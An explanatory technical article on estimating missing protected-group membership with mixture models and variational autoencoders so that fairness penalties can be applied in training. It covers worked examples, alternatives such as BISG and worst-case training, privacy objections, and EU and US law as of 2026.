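# Inferring unrecorded group membership with latent-variable models for fairness-constrained training

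## The problem and the tools needed to follow it

Group fairness means that some statistic of a model's predictions, such as the share of people it approves, is the same across groups defined by sex, race or another protected attribute. Most methods for training a model to meet such a condition require the group of each person in the training data, but often nobody recorded it. One workaround is to treat the missing group as a hidden variable, estimate it from the available data with a probabilistic model, and use the estimate in place of the true value.

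The major British motor insurers told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they neither collect data on race or ethnicity nor use it in pricing. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a late 2025 research note by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues on the regulator's staff, found across 6.1 million policies that average premiums rise with the share of local residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. In Luton, where that share is 43% and the average premium was £627, the unadjusted difference was almost £300. It fell to £28 after the staff accounted for expected claims costs, age, rural or urban location and policy details.

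Most of the difference therefore corresponds to differences in claims costs, and the note is descriptive, so it is not evidence that insurers discriminate. But prices that take no account of ethnicity still vary with it. The staff could not measure this variation for individuals because they didn't have policyholders' ethnicity, so they used census figures for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

### Why dropping the attribute is not enough

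Leaving the protected attribute S out of the model's inputs is a safeguard known as fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it ineffective because of "redundant encodings", which are other features that can be used to predict S. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2021), in *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*, give an example from car insurance, where a car's colour and model, combined with the driver's occupation, can make the price depend on gender.

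Many features that are each only slightly correlated with S can together predict it well, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in their textbook chapter *Classification*. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution in two equally large groups, with the same spread and with means 0.2 standard deviations apart. The best guess of someone's group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent within each group, accuracy rises to Φ(0.2 × √100 / 2) = Φ(1), or about 84%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A model trained only to predict Y will pick up this information whenever group membership helps to predict Y.

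A course text, Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, shows the effect in a simulation of 5,000 people. Repayment depends on a person's ability to repay and, modestly, on S. A proxy, comparable to a postcode, depends on both. A logistic regression given S, ability and the proxy produced mean predictions that differed by 0.105 between the groups. A regression given only the proxy produced a gap of 0.147, but that model also lacked the ability variable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping S. A linear approximation suggests that dropping S alone would have left a gap of about 0.04. Unawareness can therefore shrink or widen a gap, and the only way to find out which is to compare the outputs by group.

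### Definitions and measures of fairness

Ŷ denotes the yes-or-no decision obtained by applying a threshold to the prediction f(X), and Ŷ = 1 is the favourable outcome. Three definitions of fairness recur in this literature.

Demographic parity makes the decision independent of the group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1).$$

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes it independent of the group among people with the same true label:

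$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from the same paper, keeps only the equation for y = 1. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

Real models rarely meet any of these exactly, so studies report how far a model is from meeting them. For example, a hypothetical lender has 100 applicants in each group, and Y = 1 means that the applicant repays.

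| Group | Repays, approved | Repays, refused | Defaults, approved | Defaults, refused | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| S = 1 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 36 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, which is 48/60 = 0.80 in group 0 and 24/40 = 0.60 in group 1. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 12/40 = 0.30 in group 0 and 12/60 = 0.20 in group 1.

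| Measure | Formula | Value here | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | $\lvert P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)\rvert$ | 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 | 0 |
| P-rule | smaller approval rate ÷ larger approval rate | 0.36 / 0.60 = 60% | 100% |
| TPR gap | $\lvert \mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0\rvert$ | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0 |
| FPR gap | $\lvert \mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0\rvert$ | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0 |

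The parity gap measures departures from demographic parity as a difference, and the P-rule measures them as a ratio. US employment guidelines of 1978 use a ratio of 80% as a screening benchmark, which this lender would fail. The TPR gap measures departures from equal opportunity, while equalized odds requires both the TPR and FPR gaps to be zero. Some papers instead report the gap in false negative rates, which is the same size as the TPR gap because the false negative rate is 1 − TPR. Grari and colleagues add it to the FPR gap and call the sum disparate mistreatment, which is 0.30 for this lender.

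These definitions can conflict. If the lender could foresee every default, it would approve 60 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1. Both error gaps would be zero, but the parity gap would still be 0.20. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ, and that it lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the approval rates match. Equalized odds avoids both problems but requires trusting Y. If the label itself reflects past injustice, as arrest records may when policing is uneven, equalizing error rates against it does little good, and the case for parity is stronger.

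Every formula above conditions on S, so without that column the lender cannot compute any of the four measures or add one to a training loss.

### Latent variables, mixture models and autoencoders

A latent variable is a quantity that a model assumes helped to produce the data but that nobody observed. Here the latent variable Z stands in for S. Three probabilities describe what one knows about it. The prior P(Z = 1) is the chance that a person belongs to group 1 before one looks at their data. The likelihood p(x | Z = 1) is how probable the recorded features x are for a member of that group. The posterior is the chance of membership once one has seen x, and Bayes' rule gives it:

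$$a(x)=P(Z=1\mid x)=\frac{P(Z=1)\,p(x\mid Z=1)}{P(Z=1)\,p(x\mid Z=1)+P(Z=0)\,p(x\mid Z=0)}.$$

Suppose 30% of applicants belong to group 1, and 60% of group 1 but only 20% of group 0 live in a certain district. The probability that an applicant from the district belongs to group 1 is then a(x) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If the applicant also has a job that is twice as common in group 1 as in group 0, and job and district are independent within each group, the odds double and a(x) rises to 0.72.

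The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies the 30%, the 60% and the 20%. In the real problem these numbers are unknown too, and the analyst has to estimate them from data in which no one's group appears. A mixture model does this by treating the population as a blend of K hidden classes, each with its own distribution of features. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, write the density of the proxy features as

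$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,f_k(x;\theta_k),$$

where p_k is the share of class k and θ_k holds the parameters of its distribution. Fitting means finding the shares and parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Bayes' rule then turns them into a posterior for each person. The formula contains classes but no names for them, and whether class 1 is women, or manual workers, or people over fifty, is a separate matter that the fit does not settle.

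A variational autoencoder (VAE) relaxes the assumption of a few discrete classes. Z becomes a vector of continuous numbers, usually with a standard normal prior, and a neural network called the decoder generates the data from it. This flexibility makes the posterior intractable, because the denominator in Bayes' rule is now an integral over every possible value of Z. A second network, the encoder, therefore approximates the posterior. Kingma and Welling's *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gives the quantity that both networks maximise, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

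$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here q_φ is the encoder, p_θ(x | z) is the decoder, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild a person's data from their Z. The KL term penalizes the encoder's distribution for that person when it differs from the prior shared by everyone. The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when the encoder's distribution matches the true posterior, so improving the encoder tightens the bound.

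The trade-off is over how much information Z carries. With no penalty for departing from the prior, the encoder could give each person their own code that reproduces their whole record; *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the KL term as what stops a VAE from becoming an ordinary, deterministic autoencoder. If the penalty is too heavy, everyone gets nearly the same posterior and Z carries nothing. A further difficulty for fairness work is that maximizing the ELBO favors any information that helps reconstruct the data, whether or not it relates to the protected group.

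### The two stages

The methods built on these models share a plan. In the first stage the analyst fits the attribute model to the recorded features, often together with the label Y, and obtains for each person in the training set a posterior for Z. In the second stage the analyst trains the predictor f on a loss with an added penalty:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]+\lambda\,D\big(f(X),Z\big).$$

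The loss ℓ measures prediction error, and D measures how strongly the predictions depend on the inferred attribute. The weight λ sets how much D counts relative to ℓ. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary predictor, and larger values reduce the dependence but also lower accuracy somewhat. *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu and Wang, 2022) uses a VAE for the first stage, and its D is the sum of the absolute covariances between the predicted class probabilities and each coordinate of the inferred vector. Grari and colleagues also use a VAE, but their D responds to non-linear dependence as well. For equalized odds, they compute D separately among people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1.

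The penalty acts on Z, but the lender's obligation is toward S, so if Z tracks S badly, a predictor can be independent of Z and still treat the real groups very differently. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that a weak proxy can lead to over- or underestimating bias. In their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, they classify the method of Grari and colleagues under "proxy demographic information".

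The analyst can normally discard the attribute model once training ends. The finished predictor takes only the features X, so nobody has to guess a new applicant's group. Grari and colleagues therefore allow the attribute model to use Y, which is unknown for a new applicant, because Z plays no part after training. By contrast, the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 adjusts a finished predictor with a different threshold for each group, so it needs every applicant's S when the decision is made.

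Lin and Booth's method is an exception among those that infer the group, because it needs the inferred group for predictions as well as for training. They regress the features on the inferred group probabilities, keep the residuals (the part of each feature that the probabilities do not linearly explain), and fit a predictor on the residuals and the probabilities. Their strictest setting forces the weights on the probabilities to zero, but computing a new person's residuals still requires that person's inferred group probabilities. A lender using this method therefore has to apply the attribute model to every applicant.

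### Fair autoencoders that are given the attribute

An older family of models looks similar but solves a different problem. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) proposed a model in which S is an observed column that both the encoder and the decoder receive as input. The latent Z is meant to represent everything about the person except S. Because the decoder already has S, storing it in Z would improve the reconstruction very little but would still increase the KL term. Z can still depend on S, particularly when S and Y are correlated, so Louizos and colleagues add a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, that grows with the difference between the distributions of Z in the two groups. They then train a classifier on Z instead of the original features.

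For Louizos and colleagues, Z is what remains after the group is removed, and a good predictor should use it, but in the methods treated here Z is the estimate of the group, and a good predictor should be independent of it. The Variational Fair Autoencoder could not be applied to the British insurers' records, because it needs the group as an input and the records have no ethnicity column. Grari and colleagues still use its central device. They give their decoder the features that S does not influence, such as age when S is sex, so that Z represents what those features cannot explain.

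## Deciding whether to infer the attribute

A lender without the S column has several alternatives to fitting a latent-variable model, some of which never assign anyone to a group. These alternatives have different requirements and offer different protections.

| Approach | What it needs | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting S, directly or through a third party | People willing to answer | The real groups, on any measure |
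| Attribute classifier, or a name-and-address method | Known S for some people, or census tables | The real groups, as far as the guesses are right |
| Clustering and rebalancing | Features and labels | Whatever groups the clusters turn out to be |
| Penalizing known proxies | A list of proxy features | The real groups, if the proxies are strong |
| Worst-case training | Features, labels and sometimes a minimum group size | Accuracy for the people the model serves worst |
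| Separate classifiers for learned groups | Features and labels | Accuracy within the learned groups |
| Latent-variable model | Features, usually labels, and an account of how S shapes them | The real groups, if Z tracks S |

### Collecting or predicting the attribute

Asking people is the only way to get S itself, but many won't answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives an example of this reluctance: only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

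People who distrust the lender may still disclose S to a trusted third party, which holds it so that the lender never has to. The third party can test the lender's model, tell the lender how strongly race correlates with postcode, or process the data to reduce bias before handing it over. But the lender then cannot check or debug the group data, and involving another organization adds another place from which the data can leak.

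If S is known for some people, the analyst can train an ordinary classifier to predict it for the rest. Of two methods in the same survey, FairDSR applies the fairness constraint only to people whose predicted group is fairly certain, while CGL assigns uncertain cases a random group, which relaxes the constraint for them. With either method, the features must have the same relationship to S among people whose S is known as among everyone else.

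For race in the United States, census tables can take the place of labelled examples. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates it with the person's address:

$$P(S=s\mid \text{surname},\text{area})\;\propto\;P(S=s\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{area}\mid S=s).$$

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1, and members of group 1 are three times as likely as members of group 0 to live in the applicant's area. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) then raises the odds that an applicant with that surname belongs to group 1 from 0.4/0.6 to 2, a probability of 67%. This calculation assumes that surname and area are independent within each group. A mixture model applies the same rule but must estimate the numbers that BISG takes from the census, so BISG is the better starting point where good tables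 exist. Most countries have no such tables for religion or sexual orientation.

### Clustering, and penalizing the proxies

*Fair Class Balancing*, by Yan, Kao and Ferrara (2020), proposes a method called KSMOTE that needs neither labelled examples nor tables. It clusters the data, treats the clusters as stand-ins for the protected groups, and adds examples to the smaller clusters until they are balanced. But the clusters may correspond to the wrong groups. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* that an analyst who wants fairness by gender may get clusters that correspond to race.

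FairRF trains a classifier without forming groups. The analyst lists features that domain knowledge links to the unrecorded attribute S, and training penalizes the correlation between each of them and the prediction. The features stay in the model as inputs. Because the list may be partly wrong, the method learns how heavily to penalize each feature.

Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee for this, and it is worth working out how strong it is. If a proxy has correlation ρ with S, and training makes the predictions exactly uncorrelated with the proxy, then

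$$|\mathrm{corr}(S,\hat Y)|\le\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The bound is 0.14 for ρ = 0.99, 0.44 for ρ = 0.9, and 0.87 for ρ = 0.5. With two equal groups and half of all applicants approved, the bounded correlation equals the parity gap, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 rules out only parity gaps above 0.87. These are worst cases and the real gap may be much smaller, but the theorem is useful only for very strong proxies.

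### Worst-case training

Another family of methods is designed to make the model work acceptably for any group that might exist, without inferring S. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, where a minority that gets poor results may leave, so the next model has even less data about it. In the paper's simulation, two groups began equal in size and accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training there was almost no data from one of them.

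Their remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(f;r)=\sup_{Q:\,D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

P is the distribution of the data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and D is the chi-squared divergence between them. R_dro is the highest average loss over all Q with D at most r. To set r, the analyst needs only a lower bound α on the smallest group's share of the population. With r = (1/α − 1)², no group of at least that size can have an average loss above R_dro. The radius r is 1 when α is a half but 81 when α is a tenth, so protecting small minorities means training against very extreme reweightings.

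DRO puts more weight on every case with a high loss, including people whose labels are wrong. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) tries to avoid this by having a second model, the adversary, choose the weights from X and Y. The adversary raises the weights where the predictor makes large errors, and the predictor then trains on the reweighted data. In the paper's experiments, a linear adversary worked best. It can pick out a region of the data where errors are common, but it can't pick out errors scattered at random. Noisy labels still made the results worse.

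Neither method aims at demographic parity. In the earlier lending example, the lender decides wrongly for 24 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 28 of 100 in group 1. These error rates are almost equal, yet the groups' approval rates differ by 24 percentage points. Even a lender that made no errors would have a parity gap. Lahoti and colleagues write that their notion of fairness "permits inequalities". Wang and colleagues review mixed evidence. Worst-case training did not improve parity in some experiments but improved equalized odds in others.

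In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) move further from parity. Their method learns to divide the population into K groups and trains a separate classifier for each. It aims for "rationality", which means that each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as a single classifier trained on everyone. It also aims for "envy-freeness", which means that each group's classifier is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's classifier. The learned groups need not correspond to sex or race, so both conditions can hold while approval rates differ widely between women and men. Cai and colleagues chose these aims because equalizing outcomes can lower accuracy, which in medicine means worse care.

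That is a good reason to prefer worst-case or separate classifiers for diagnosis or speech recognition, where everyone wants a correct answer from the model. It is a weaker reason for loans or jobs, especially if past discrimination has distorted the labels, because all three methods treat Y as the truth.

Some methods that use no group data still aim for parity between groups. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier's predictions on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants. Gaps between racial groups were at most 13 percentage points among the least confident predictions, while the largest gaps among the most confident predictions were 35 to 37 points. They therefore use a model initialized on low-confidence cases to restrain the main model. This procedure doesn't refer to any particular attribute, so an analyst concerned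 about sex has no reason to expect it to reduce gaps between the sexes specifically.

### When a generative model is the better choice

The remaining case for latent-variable models is fairly narrow. The analyst wants parity or equalized odds for a particular attribute S, doesn't know anyone's value of S, has no suitable tables, and has several proxies, none of them strong.

Inferring S has an advantage over FairRF because it combines the proxies into one estimate. In the earlier example, the means of 100 weak features each differ by 0.2 standard deviations between two equal groups. Each feature has a correlation of only 0.10 with S, but their sum has a correlation of 0.71. Making the predictions uncorrelated with the sum limits their correlation with S to 0.71. Making them uncorrelated with all 100 features separately gives the same limit but places 100 restrictions on the predictor instead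 of one, and most of what the extra restrictions remove is unrelated to S. A good estimate of S would therefore let the predictor keep more useful information for the same protection.

A latent-variable model has to find the right combination without seeing S. The analyst therefore needs a defensible account of which features S does and doesn't influence, and what else could make the proxies vary together. Wang and colleagues criticize the method of Grari and colleagues because it requires a causal graph drawn in advance and gives the analyst little means of judging how well the features reflect S. If the only argument for the model is that it fits the data, then Z is just an unlabelled cluster, and the objection to KSMOTE applies equally.

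### Objections to inferring, and a reply

People may have good reasons not to disclose the attribute. According to Wang and colleagues, some job applicants withhold their gender when they apply in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. An employer that estimates it anyway overrides their choice, even if it does so to treat them fairly. The employer also creates a record that someone could later steal or use for another purpose.

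The estimate will often be wrong, and some people are more likely to be misclassified than others. In the earlier example, 60% of group 1 lived in one district. Hard assignment by district would put the other 40%, who least resemble the rest of their group, into group 0, and the fairness penalty would count them with the majority. Soft assignment reduces the error but still gives them a low probability of belonging to their own group.

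Some attributes may leave you nothing to check the estimate against. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev et al., 2021) argues that sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing from data, unknown, or impossible to measure. People may not have told anyone, may not be sure, or may describe themselves differently in a few years. A guess about someone's sexual orientation can also put them in danger, whether or not it is right, because some countries criminalize same-sex relationships.

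The main reply is that nobody can correct a disparity they cannot detect. Without some estimate of ethnicity, the staff of the British regulator could not have found that motor premiums rise with the minority share of an area. Refusing to infer ethnicity also leaves existing disparities in place without the consent of the people affected.

The argument that inference makes disparities visible is persuasive for measurement, but it does less to justify assigning a group to each individual. The regulator's staff needed only census figures for areas, whereas training with an inferred attribute requires an estimate for every person. The case for training must therefore also show that the estimate is reasonably accurate, that the organization will delete it afterwards, and that a less intrusive method would not do. Outside figures can help to test the accuracy of estimates of race or sex, but usually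 not of sexual orientation. The argument fails there because an estimate that nobody can check doesn't make a disparity visible.

### European law as of December 2026

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an estimate of someone's sex falls under the ordinary rules for personal data.

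In August 2022, the Court of Justice ruled on indirect information in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials to publish declarations naming their spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing a special category. The case did not involve a statistical guess, and a posterior of 0.56 is much weaker evidence than a partner's name. But a model built to estimate each person's ethnicity is meant to reveal a sensitive trait, so the cautious reading is that Article 9 applies.

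An organization then needs an exception, and the EU widened the most relevant one this year. The AI Act of 2024 already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Its preamble calls bias correction a "substantial public interest", tying the permission to one of the exceptions in GDPR Article 9. The Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be necessary, but legislators restored the test of strict necessity, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

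Article 4a sets six conditions, and several of them bear directly on the choice of method:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be unable to do the job. An organization that infers ethnicity may have to explain why penalizing known proxies would not have been enough.
- No other party may receive or access the special-category data, which makes it hard to use this permission for a scheme in which a third party holds S.
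- The organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. This suits methods that discard the attribute model after training. It fits badly with the method of Lin and Booth, which estimates the group of every new applicant.

The remaining conditions concern security, limits on reuse, access control, and written reasons for the processing. The GDPR may also change. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislature.

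### US credit law as of December 2026

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions mostly cover testing for compliance with fair-lending rules, and mortgage lenders must collect some of this information. Because the ban is on asking, lenders and regulators have turned to estimates such as BISG.

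The larger change this year concerns disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but harms a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. It expressly removes the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

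Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations filed one in Washington, D.C., in May, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other in federal district court in Boston on 29 October, according to a press release from a group that represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose disparate-impact liability, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors to keep testing for it.

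Lenders therefore still have reason to measure disparities, but using inferred race to train a model carries a legal risk. Under the rule, lenders can still be liable for disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of their group. A predictor that takes estimated race as an input, as Lin and Booth's does, is probably the most exposed to such a claim. A training penalty is easier to defend because the finished model never uses the estimate, although the penalty still uses estimated race to change who gets a loan.

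## Fitting a mixture model

An analyst inferring S can start with a mixture model, which needs no neural network and has few enough parameters to inspect one by one. Lin and Booth divide the features into proxies, whose distribution depends on the group, and the rest, which they treat as independent of the group. Their attribute model uses only the proxies and excludes the label Y, which Grari and colleagues include in theirs.

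### The model and the posterior

The mixture formula given earlier combines the class shares p_k with each class's distribution f_k, whose form depends on the type of proxy.

For continuous proxies, such as income or commuting distance, f_k is a multivariate normal density. Each class has its own vector of means μ_k, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ:

$$f_k(x)=|2\pi\Sigma|^{-1/2}\exp\left\{-\tfrac12(x-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k)\right\}.$$

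For categorical proxies, f_k is a product-multinomial distribution. Class k has a probability π_kdℓ that proxy d takes level ℓ, and the model multiplies the probabilities of the levels x_d that the person actually has:

$$f_k(x)=\prod_{d=1}^{D}\pi_{k\,d\,x_d}.$$

Multiplying the proxies' densities is valid only under local independence, meaning that within a class, one proxy carries no information about another. When some proxies are continuous and others categorical, Lin and Booth multiply the two kinds of density. In that version they also make the covariance matrix Σ diagonal, so all proxies are independent of one another within a class. *StepMix* (2023) describes a Python package that fits such combined models.

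With K classes, person i's posterior for class k is

$$a_{ik}=\frac{p_k\,f_k(x_i)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}p_l\,f_l(x_i)}.$$

### The EM algorithm

An analyst who knew everyone's class could estimate the parameters by averaging within each class. An analyst who knew the parameters could compute everyone's posterior. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts with neither and alternates between the two calculations:

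1. Choose starting values for the shares p_k and the parameters of each f_k.
2. In the E-step, compute every a_ik from the current values.
3. In the M-step, re-estimate the parameters, counting each person as a fractional member of every class. Someone with a posterior of 0.7 for class 1 counts as 0.7 of a person there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood of the data barely changes.

The M-step formulas are weighted averages:

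$$p_k=\frac1n\sum_i a_{ik},\qquad \mu_k=\frac{\sum_i a_{ik}\,x_i}{\sum_i a_{ik}},\qquad \pi_{kd\ell}=\frac{\sum_i a_{ik}\,\mathbb 1\{x_{id}=\ell\}}{\sum_i a_{ik}}.$$

The new Σ is the average of (x_i − μ_k)(x_i − μ_k)ᵀ over all people and classes, again with weights a_ik. A round never lowers the likelihood (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025), but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum.

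### Three proxies, worked through

One of Lin and Booth's simulations has two groups and three yes-or-no proxies. The probabilities of a "1" are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in group 1 and (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) in group 0. Suppose the groups are equally large and a person has the pattern (0, 1, 0). The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384 in group 1 and 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.090 in group 0. The equal priors cancel, so a(x) = 0.384 / (0.384 + 0.090), or about 0.81.

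| Pattern | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 0 | People per 1,000 | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.256 | 0.210 | 233 | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.064 | 0.210 | 137 | 0.23 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.384 | 0.090 | 237 | 0.81 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 93 | 0.52 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.064 | 0.140 | 102 | 0.31 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.016 | 0.140 | 78 | 0.10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 78 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.024 | 0.060 | 42 | 0.29 |

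The best guess for each pattern is the group in which it is more probable. Adding up the larger probability in each row and halving the total gives an accuracy of 69%. Lin and Booth's recovery theorem for categorical proxies generalizes this calculation. It assumes that the analyst knows the parameters, so estimated parameters can give an accuracy of at most 69%. Using the second proxy alone would give 65%.

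Hard assignment is correct for 83% of group 1 but only 55% of group 0, so it puts 64% of the population in group 1 when the true share is 50%. The posterior probabilities of belonging to group 1 average exactly 50%, which is one reason to use them directly instead of converting them to group labels.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 people with exactly these counts but doesn't know the parameters. EM might start from equal shares, with guesses of (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) for group 1 and (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) for group 0. The E-step gives the 237 people with pattern (0, 1, 0) a posterior of 0.77, so they contribute 183 people to group 1. All eight patterns together contribute 555, of whom 122 have a "1" on the first proxy, so the M-step's new estimate for that proxy in group 1 is 122/555 = 0.22. After one round, the estimates are (0.22, 0.54, 0.26) for group 1 and (0.40, 0.33, 0.46) for group 0. Most are much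 closer to the truth than the guesses were, but group 1's share has risen to 56%, which later rounds would have to undo.

Within each group the proxies are independent, so the algorithm can infer the groups only from correlations between proxies in the pooled population. These correlations are weak, between 0.07 and 0.09 in absolute value. Anything else that makes the proxies vary together, such as age or wealth, could easily produce larger ones.

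### How far apart the groups must be

With one continuous proxy and two equally large groups, the best rule puts the cutoff halfway between the two group means. If the means are d standard deviations apart, the rule misclassifies a person only if they are more than d/2 standard deviations from their own group's mean in the direction of the other group's. The accuracy is therefore Φ(d/2), which is 69% at d = 1, 84% at d = 2 and 93% at d = 3. A continuous proxy with d = 1 is about as informative as the three yes-or-no proxies together.

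For several continuous proxies, the distance between classes k and l becomes

$$\delta_{kl}=\sqrt{(\mu_k-\mu_l)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_k-\mu_l)},$$

which takes account of correlation within classes, so a proxy that merely repeats another adds nothing. The 100 weak features of the earlier example have δ = 2.

Unequal groups are harder. In their proof, Lin and Booth derive the probability that a member of class k has a higher posterior for class l:

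$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(p_l/p_k)}{\delta_{kl}}-\frac{\delta_{kl}}{2}\right).$$

For a minority of 10% and δ = 1, hard assignment misclassifies about 95% of the minority and less than 1% of the majority. Overall accuracy is 90%, which the analyst could match by assigning everyone to the majority. For fairness, a very small or very large p is closer to the worst case, since hard assignment then misses nearly the whole minority. Lin and Booth call it a "best-case scenario" for categorical proxies because accuracy approaches 100%. In their simulation, accuracy rose steadily as p moved away from one half, even when the proxies had identical distributions in both groups.

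Their separation condition for a single continuous proxy avoids this trap. The rule has an error rate of at most α if the smallest distance between any two classes satisfies

$$\delta_{\min}\;\ge\;z+\sqrt{z^2+2\log\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\right),$$

where p_max and p_min are the shares of the largest and smallest classes. The proof bounds the error within each class, so a large majority cannot hide failures in a small minority. For 95% accuracy, two equal groups need a distance of 3.3, and a 10% minority needs 4.3.

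Lin and Booth tested the condition on three groups with shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, for which it also requires a gap of about 4.3 standard deviations between means. At each of six separations, they simulated ten datasets of 1,000 people and fitted the mixture to each by EM. The error was essentially below 5% once the smallest gap reached 4.3. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because with known parameters the exact formula gives 95% overall accuracy in this design at a gap of 3, although only 91% for the smallest group. Both gaps are severe requirements. At 4.3 standard deviations, two groups hardly overlap, so a proxy that strong would almost be a record of S.

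### Screening the proxies, and what can go wrong

Features that are unrelated to S add noise to the fit. Lin and Booth therefore propose to screen the candidates. For each candidate feature, or small set of features, they fit a separate mixture, infer a grouping from it, and train a fair predictor with respect to that grouping. They then keep one grouping by a rule that depends on the type of label:

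- If Y is continuous, they keep the grouping whose fair predictions correlate most strongly with Y.
- If Y is binary, they compute the average label in each inferred group, giving less weight to people whose membership is uncertain. They keep the grouping with the smallest difference between these averages, or weigh the difference against accuracy.

Neither rule measures how well a grouping matches S, and both can lead the analyst to choose one that doesn't. In the binary case from the earlier lending example, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay, a difference of 0.20. A grouping based on some feature unrelated to repayment would have a difference near zero, so the rule would select it over the true grouping. The predictor would then be trained to be fair between two groups that barely differed in repayment, and the reported disparity would be misleadingly small.

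*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a deliberate version of this, in which someone adds or removes sensitive attributes until an analysis makes the model look fair. Lin and Booth don't intend to do this, but an automatic search for the smallest disparity can have the same effect.

The rule for continuous labels has a related bias. Under the strictest fairness setting, the predictor uses only the feature residuals, so its predictions stay accurate if the grouping has little to do with Y. When S is strongly related to Y, which is when fairness toward S matters most, removing S reduces accuracy and makes the rule less likely to choose the correct grouping.

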